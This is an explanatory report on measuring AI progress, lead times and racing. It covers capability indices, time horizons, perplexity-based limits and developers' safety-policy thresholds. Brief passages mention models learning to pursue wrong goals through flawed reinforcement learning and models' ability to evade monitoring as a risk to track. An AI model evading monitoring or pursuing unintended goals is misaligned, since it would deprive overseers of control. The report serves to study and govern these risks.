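# Estimating the pace of AI progress and the effects of racing from evidence beyond tests of single models

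## What has to be estimated, and why tests of one model cannot show it

The pace of AI progress is how fast the most capable AI models improve. A handful of companies largely determine it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among their Chinese rivals. These developers use thousands of specialised chips to train models, large programs that learn from data, and release stronger ones every few months. Governments, researchers and the developers themselves want to know whether the pace is changing and how far ahead the leader is. They also worry about racing, where developers move faster or spend less on safety because of what rivals do, or what they expect rivals to do.

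The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given date. Published data usually cover only released models, so the true frontier may be more advanced. Most evidence about a model comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems or science questions, with a rule for scoring the answers. Before a release, a developer typically runs dozens of benchmarks, adds tests for dangerous abilities and bad tendencies, and publishes the results. Any such test or set of tests of one model is called a single-model evaluation.

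These evaluations can be very thorough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. Anthropic tested whether the model could help people make biological weapons, how well it found and exploited software flaws, and how often it took destructive or reckless actions while pursuing a user's goal. The cybersecurity results were the main reason Anthropic withheld the model from general release and offered it only to partners that maintain important software. If Anthropic had released it to everyone, rivals might have caught up sooner or hurried out models of their own. Tests of the model can't show whether they would have, because that depends on people at other companies.

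### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse means someone uses AI for a bad end, such as making fake videos for political disruption. An accident means a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the bad user or faulty system at the last step before the harm. They proposed also taking a structural perspective, by examining how a technology changes the incentives around it and how existing incentives shape the technology.

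The difference shows up in what one would change to prevent the harm. With misuse, it is the malicious person's motives or access. With accidents, it is the engineer's care or competence. With a structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour may leave the danger about where it was. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical case is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to bring on and widen the war, although the trains ran exactly as intended. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.)

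Their other case is a crash in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The vision system could have done well if tested alone. The crash was an accident in the ordinary sense, but competition helped to cause it. The categories therefore overlap, and most real cases probably mix them.

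A structural effect works through the choices and relations of many actors, rather than through one model's behaviour or one person's misuse of it. For example, a release has structural effects if it speeds up the whole field, shortens the leader's lead, or pushes rivals to cut corners.

### Four quantities

The pace of progress is how fast the frontier's measured capability rises per unit of time. If the best model scores 140 on some scale in January and the best model a year later scores 155, the pace is 15 points a year. Lead time is how many months a follower trails the leader. The strength of racing is how much developers change their speed or their safety work in response to rivals. An example is how many weeks a company cuts from its pre-release testing for each month a competitor takes off its lead.

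The remaining quantity is the causal effect of one decision, such as a release, on the pace, the lead or the racing. It is a difference between two outcomes:

effect of the release = outcome with the release − outcome without the release

Nobody ever observes both terms. If the company releases the model, the second term is what would have happened if it hadn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader is eight months ahead when it releases a model and five months ahead half a year later. If the lead would otherwise have stayed at eight months, the release shortened it by three. If rivals were already gaining and the lead would have shrunk to six months anyway, the release shortened it by one. If the lead would have shrunk to four months without the release, because the leader needed the revenue to keep up its research, the release added a month. The observed fall from eight months to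 five is compatible with all three cases, so a before-and-after comparison is never enough by itself to show the effect of the release.

### The same model, released twice

Suppose a model with a fixed set of scores could be released when its nearest rivals are one month behind or when they are eighteen months behind. Assume, purely for the arithmetic, that rivals who can use and study the model reach its level in half the time they would otherwise have needed. Release then shortens the developer's lead by about two weeks in the first case. In the second, it shortens the lead by nine months, and the world gets a second developer at that level nine months early.

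Racing pressure, by contrast, may well be greater when the lead is small. A developer that is one month ahead cannot spend six more weeks on safety tests without falling behind, and a rival that close has a strong reason to hurry. A developer that is eighteen months ahead could spend those six weeks and keep most of its lead. This is only an expectation, since formal models of racing do not all agree on how a lead changes behaviour. Still, the two releases differ in their consequences, even though the single-model evaluation is identical in both cases.

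Better tests of the model would not help, because the missing information concerns the other developers. The model's scores are still one input to the estimate, since a mediocre model gives rivals nothing to copy and no reason to hurry.

### How a release could change the pace and the lead

A release can prove that something is possible. The clearest recent case is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long speculated that this would give models new abilities. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that although OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The timing fits their account but doesn't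 establish it, because DeepSeek may have been well on its way to R1 before September. In that case, o1 brought R1 forward by less than it seems, or not at all.

More directly, rivals can copy by reading published papers, building on models that anyone may download, hiring away staff, stealing, or using distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic documented distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it depends heavily on whether and how the developer releases that model. Leads in some other technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, capital and know-how that rivals cannot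 download. An AI lead that rests mainly on chips should likewise be harder to copy than one that rests on a clever training method.

An impressive release can also attract investment, which pays for chips and researchers and so raises the pace. Its effect on the lead depends on who gets the money. Spending may escalate between countries, because each side sees the other's spending as a sign of aggressive intent and spends more in response. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race with China can help create that race.

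Rivals may respond by bringing a launch forward or dropping some of the testing that would have delayed it. Earlier launches are easy to mistake for faster progress in the data, because if three companies each launch two months early, the public frontier jumps even though nobody's research has sped up.

Finally, developers use AI in AI research, which requires no public release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop of July 2025, found that leading companies were already using their best models to help build better ones, often before the public had access. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked, according to the company's own figures in Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. This figure measures labour, and progress was not necessarily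 three or four times as fast, since much research has to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips.

A developer should extend its lead over rivals if it keeps a strong research model to itself. Releasing the model lets rivals use it in their own research and exposes it to copying. So it is uncertain even whether such a model would widen or narrow the lead until someone estimates these effects separately.

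### Who needs the estimates

Developers need these estimates when they consider slowing down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did so because of a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and early evidence that its own model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. How far such a pause sets a developer back depends on its lead, and on whether rivals use the time to catch up or take the chance to slow down too.

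The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore makes some of its promises depend on its position relative to competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead". The policy doesn't give this lead as a number of months, but someone at the company would have to estimate one.

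Governments are in a weaker position because they see less. Toner and colleagues concluded that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. OpenAI itself called for common measurements in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026.

### Thresholds stated as a rate of progress

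Some safety policies make the pace of progress itself a trigger. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic treats AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automation. Acceleration counts as dramatic when one year brings the progress that would normally take two. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means reaching roughly 81 in one year, not 18. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs does not necessarily double the pace.

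The baseline has been harder to define. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compared the pace of progress only with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. That comparison is a progress multiplier, or how many times faster progress is with AI's help than it would be without it. Since July, the pace must also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic observed, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed significantly. This second condition resembles a slope ratio, which is the pace after some date divided by the pace before it.

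The progress multiplier and the slope ratio can differ. Suppose the frontier used to gain 10 points a year and still does, but would have slowed to 5 without AI's help. The progress multiplier is then 2 and the slope ratio is 1. This could cross the threshold under the April wording, but not under the July wording, which would require a pace of 20 points a year. Anthropic's reason for the July wording is that if AI's help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may well continue instead of accelerating. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

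When Anthropic applied the threshold to Mythos Preview, it needed evidence from beyond the model. This included a capability index, which is a single number per model fitted to scores on many benchmarks. Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research, so it judged that the threshold had not been crossed. It held that conclusion with less confidence than for any prior model.

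OpenAI's threshold is higher. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates AI self-improvement as "Critical" if a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its model o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still applying it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar but vaguer trigger, AI progress that accelerates substantially from historical rates.

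If AI tripled the pace of progress, that would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because Anthropic refers to aggregate capabilities and OpenAI to the time between its own model generations. Both companies still have to measure a pace, choose a baseline and decide how much of the change AI caused.

That also suggests the order of the work. Researchers need to put models from different years on a common scale before they can test whether the pace has changed, and they need to establish a change before attributing it to computing power, algorithms, researchers and AI's own help. The same scale converts a gap in scores into months of lead, and past releases give some idea of how quickly copying reduces a lead. Estimating the effects of racing requires other evidence, first from theoretical models of how competitors should behave and then from what developers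 actually do. To estimate the counterfactual, researchers can also ask forecasters, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-4, or use market prices. An estimate for a single decision comes last because it has to draw on all of these.

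## Putting many models on one scale

To measure the pace of progress over several years, researchers have to compare models that no single benchmark can compare. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. By then the best models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. New, hard benchmarks can't separate weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was far more capable. On WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, o1 and o3 would probably both score near 100%.

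Developers therefore keep moving to harder tests, and a model from 2020 may share no benchmark with a model from 2026. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put such models on one scale by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A simple average of the available scores would make a model tested only on hard benchmarks look worse than a weaker one tested only on easy benchmarks. Examiners use a similar technique, item response theory, to compare candidates who took different exams.

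### From scores to capabilities

The method rests on one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, converts these three values into the model's expected score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that the questions are all about equally hard, so scores rise quickly over a short stretch of the scale. A shallow slope means that the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions and can separate models over a wider range.

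Turning the equation round gives the capability that a score implies:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. One model scores 70% on the first benchmark, which has a difficulty of 130. Since ln(0.7/0.3) is 0.847, dividing by the slope gives 8.5, and the model's capability is 130 + 8.5 = 138.5. Another model scores 40% on the second benchmark, which has a difficulty of 145. Here ln(0.4/0.6) is −0.405, so its capability is 145 − 4.1 = 140.9, which is higher than the first model's despite its lower score.

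In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so they have to be estimated from models that were run on more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a new one, and the two models have no benchmark in common. A third model scores 80% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model is 13.9 points above the old model and 13.9 points below the new one, so the new model is about 28 points stronger than the old one.

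Real data contains many such links, and they aren't perfectly consistent. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer because these link the benchmarks poorly. A computer set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then adjusted them all to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones (by least squares, with a small penalty on large values).

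Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For its public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI instead fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI score is meaningful only relative to other scores. For example, a gain of 10 points is half the difference between those two models.

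ECI now draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four of them to receive an ECI score. Epoch fits all the data together, so new results can slightly shift the score of an old model that nobody has retested. Anyone comparing models from different years should take all the scores from the same fit.

### Where an index goes wrong

The most serious weakness for measuring the frontier is a shortage of hard benchmarks, without which a real jump in capability could go almost unnoticed. On the benchmark of difficulty 130 above, scores of 97%, 98% and 99% imply capabilities of 164.8, 168.9 and 176.0. A single percentage point, which could be luck or a few wrong answers in the key, therefore moves the estimate by four to seven points. Near the middle of the curve, going from 50% to 51% moves it by only 0.4. If 3% of the key is wrong, even a perfect model scores about 97%, and its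 estimated capability from this benchmark alone can never be much above 165.

Very new benchmarks have the same problem at the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because hardly any model had done well on them yet. The estimates improve once stronger models come out, which is another reason old index values change.

Developers can also train models for the tests. The index then overstates what those models can do elsewhere, and if the industry does more of this each year, the index rises faster than the abilities people care about. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, do it more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the closed frontier than they are. Developers may also report only their flattering results. Epoch runs its own tests and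 collects scores from independent leaderboards to reduce this bias, but neither step helps much when a developer has trained a model for the benchmark.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted equation accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average, and for those with more than 25 scores, 71%. The prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found a second dimension in much the same data. He named it "Claudiness", meaning strength at code combined with weakness at vision and mathematics.

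The ranking of two close rivals can depend on which benchmarks are in the set. The set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two halves roughly doubles its weight. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help to show when a rise in the general index comes mostly from one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as would be expected of a model that scores 160 overall.

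### Other indices, and prices

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for the internal index it used to judge Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes, the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic can place unreleased models on this scale, and rivals cannot train for its private benchmarks because they have never seen them. However, few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked and the index's numbers do not match ECI's. Outsiders also cannot check most of the data.

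Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for buyers, chooses the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index and sets their weights by hand. Anyone can see why a model got its score, and adding a model doesn't change earlier scores. But averaging counts every percentage point equally. A rise from 1% to 11% on a benchmark and a rise from 50% to 60% both add ten points to an unweighted average, but on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, the first corresponds to 25 points of capability and the second to four. The index also saturates when its benchmarks do, and when the company replaces them, the old and new versions no longer form one series. The index is therefore more useful for choosing among current models than for measuring progress over several years.

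Another approach is to track the price of a fixed level of capability. If the cheapest model that scores 60% on a science test costs a dollar per question one year and ten cents the next, the price of that capability has fallen tenfold. This method needs only one benchmark and gives a result in money. But it measures how quickly a capability gets cheaper once some model has it, and prices can keep falling even if the best models stop improving. Prices also depend on profit margins and whether companies sell at a loss.

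### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its scale. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

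The main attraction of hours is that they are much easier to grasp than index points, but they are also easy to misread. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model fails half the tasks of that length, not that it works for 12 hours or can stand in for an employee for a day and a half. For a user who needs 80% reliability, the horizon is much shorter. With an invented slope of 0.6, it would be a tenth of the 50% horizon, or a little over an hour.

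The measurement also gets less reliable as models improve. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a human would take, because paying experts to spend weeks on a test is expensive. By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of the tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). One open-ended task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved faster at tasks that a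 computer can check automatically than at those that need judgement, so a time horizon describes performance on the kind of task METR used to measure it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons that forecasters extrapolated from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about real work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. But a factor of 30 or 40 is still too large to ignore when inferring from a benchmark how much research a model can do by itself.

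*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, argues that METR's longer tasks also require more specialist knowledge and harder problem-solving. A model could therefore gain a longer horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at keeping a long piece of work on course. Like ECI, time horizons combine several abilities into one number, though this is harder to notice when the unit is time.

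### The dispute over perplexity

All these scales depend on tests that somebody has to write and that eventually become too easy for models, whereas perplexity needs only text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so "loss" and "log-perplexity" are the same quantity. Lower values of loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

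In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reports the company's loss figures and proposes them as a common measure for the industry. He argues that progress in predicting text underlies most of the advances in AI. The figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

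Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called on AI companies to limit how far their systems surpass people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows.

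Such a scheme needs a measure that keeps working as models improve. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up while many benchmarks became obsolete. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in his reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sets out three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

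The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Kaplan supports this by comparing OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index. The index scores below come from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on his reply. The losses come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese opinion column. The table's last column gives the values that Ho and colleagues found in 2025.

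| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan judges OpenAI's measure by a private index from his own company, Anthropic. But Ho and colleagues' scale puts the four models in the same order, so this part of his case doesn't depend on Anthropic's data.

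The omission affects efforts to measure the pace of progress as well as efforts to limit it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Loss alone would suggest that OpenAI made almost no progress while it developed reasoning models.

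The second drawback Kaplan sees is that developers could easily evade the limit by changing training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of training a model never to write the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite without limiting what else it could do. The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models learn to pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

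Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company cuts text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln(p) add up to 900 for each. If one company's system cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If the other's cuts it into 1,300, the loss is 0.69, and that model seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if everyone used the same text. But OpenAI measured its losses on code kept out of training, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and Anthropic used its own data,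 so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow AI progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He corrected for differences in tokens and fitted each model's ECI score to its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole. Using web text instead of code made little difference. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

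Ivanov is unsure that it carries over, and there are reasons to expect errors in both directions. Companies under a limit would move staff and chips into reinforcement learning, so more than half the pace might continue. But some open-weight developers rely on distillation from stronger closed models, and a limit on those models would remove that source of improvement.

Kaplan still proposes to track loss, alongside models' capabilities after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring those capabilities means returning to the capability index and the difficulty of keeping enough hard benchmarks in it.

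### Straight lines and exponential curves

Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the unit. When Epoch AI launched ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the frontier gains 15 points every year, its ECI score rises in a straight line, while its time horizon doubles about three times a year, growing from one hour to eight after one year and 64 after two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which also grows roughly in a straight line.

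Shifting the zero of a scale or stretching the whole scale evenly cannot create an acceleration. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 260 and 300, a pace that doubled would still double. Nonlinear changes to the scale can create one. Suppose a frontier rises from 100 to 110 to 120, gaining 10 points each year. Squaring those values gives 10,000, 12,100 and 14,400, so the second year's gain is about 10% larger than the first. The squared capabilities would predict every benchmark score exactly as well as the originals if a suitably altered curve replaced the logistic function. The data are therefore much stronger evidence of which of two models is more capable than of whether two steps on the scale are equal, and the choice of curve alone could produce a change of pace as small as 10%.

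## Testing whether the pace has changed

The accelerations now in dispute are far larger than the 10% that a different choice of curve could produce. Researchers have reported that the pace of progress across the whole frontier nearly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled from late 2025. They test for such changes by fitting a straight line to frontier models' scores over time, then fitting a line whose slope can change at some date. If the second line fits better by more than chance would explain, the pace has probably changed.

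### One line or two

The choice of models comes first. In its analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI kept only those that beat every earlier ECI score, which left 17. It then fitted a line with one bend:

score = starting level + old pace × time + extra pace × time since the breakpoint

Before the breakpoint, the last term is zero. After it, the new pace is the old pace plus the extra pace.

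Researchers can fix the breakpoint in advance, for example at the release of a particular model, or estimate it from the data. Epoch tried 5,000 dates, excluding the earliest and latest tenth of the period because a line can fit almost any one or two points at the edge. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, with the pace rising from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The slope ratio, the new pace divided by the old, is 1.85, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration.

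A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a fair comparison has to penalise it for its extra parameters. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) both do this, and lower scores are better. With 17 models, AIC adds 2 for each parameter and BIC adds about 2.8. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four. Even with the larger penalty, the bent line scored better, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. The AIC difference of 5.2 corresponds to odds of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5 to 1, in favour of a bend. Those odds are probably too high, because a date picked as the best of 5,000 can fit noise more easily than an ordinary parameter can.

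To see how far the result depended on particular models, Epoch repeated the fit on sets of models drawn at random from the data, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all. The middle 90% of these runs gave slope ratios from 1.3 to 3.1 and breakpoints from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line scored better than the straight one in about 90% of runs on AIC and 80% on BIC. The evidence that the pace rose is fairly strong, but the size and date of the increase are much less certain than "90% in April 2024" suggests.

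### A bend or a jump

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after that entire range of dates. The method probably explains the mismatch. The two halves of a bent line have to meet, so if a new kind of model brings a sudden jump in capability, the line has to bend before the jump to reach the new level.

Epoch AI's update of September 2026 fitted two separate lines instead. Scores rose about 6 points a year across ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and about 14 points a year across thirteen record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in about February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.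 A method that requires the lines to join at a bend would therefore place the bend too early.

The bent line also can't represent a gradual acceleration. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each shape to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. This guards against choosing curves that fit the past well only because they are flexible. Epoch did this for ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to write machine-learning code without outside tools.

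Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the first three measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. All of these fits describe the past similarly but would give very different forecasts, so the acceleration is much better established than its shape. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not directed their training at such constrained tasks, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably.

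The three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. They therefore support one another less than three unrelated measures would.

The ratio of the new slope to the old one depends on when the old trend starts, as METR's time horizons show. Epoch's bent-line analysis found that these horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. In the same data, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, o1-preview had 22 minutes in September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 289 minutes in November 2025. The horizon thus doubled every 267 days between the first two models and every 118 days between the last two, a slope ratio of 2.3. If the old trend starts with GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of about two seconds, the earlier doubling time is 195 days and the ratio falls to 1.6.

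According to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a collection of charts on AI progress, METR's data up to April 2026 show that time horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. The best model had reached a time horizon of roughly 17 hours, just past the 16 hours above which METR considered its measurements unreliable. Testing for a further change in 2026 would therefore need the longer tasks from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

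### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the slope ratio to its own models in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using an internal index. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimated pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the breakpoint to Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, changed the estimates to 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

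A simple calculation shows why the date matters so much. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave the trend through Opus 4.6 as 13.6 points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. Suppose the new line starts on the old trend at the breakpoint and runs straight to Mythos Preview. Then:

slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × years from the breakpoint to Mythos Preview)

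| Months from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 1.2 |

Every row uses the same model and score. Anthropic's own ratios differ a little because it fitted lines through all the models instead of joining two points. It is less misleading to divide the excess by the old pace, which gives 5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years. Mythos Preview was therefore about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, wherever one puts the breakpoint.

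The ratio also depends on the date assigned to Mythos Preview. The model gained about 8 points from the breakpoint two months earlier. If that gain had taken one month, the ratio would be 7.1, and if it had taken three, 2.4. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April without releasing it to the general public. *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an analysis of public data, points out that most trend lines date other models by general release, which may come weeks or months after a developer has a working model. For example, OpenAI publicised results for o3 months before releasing it.

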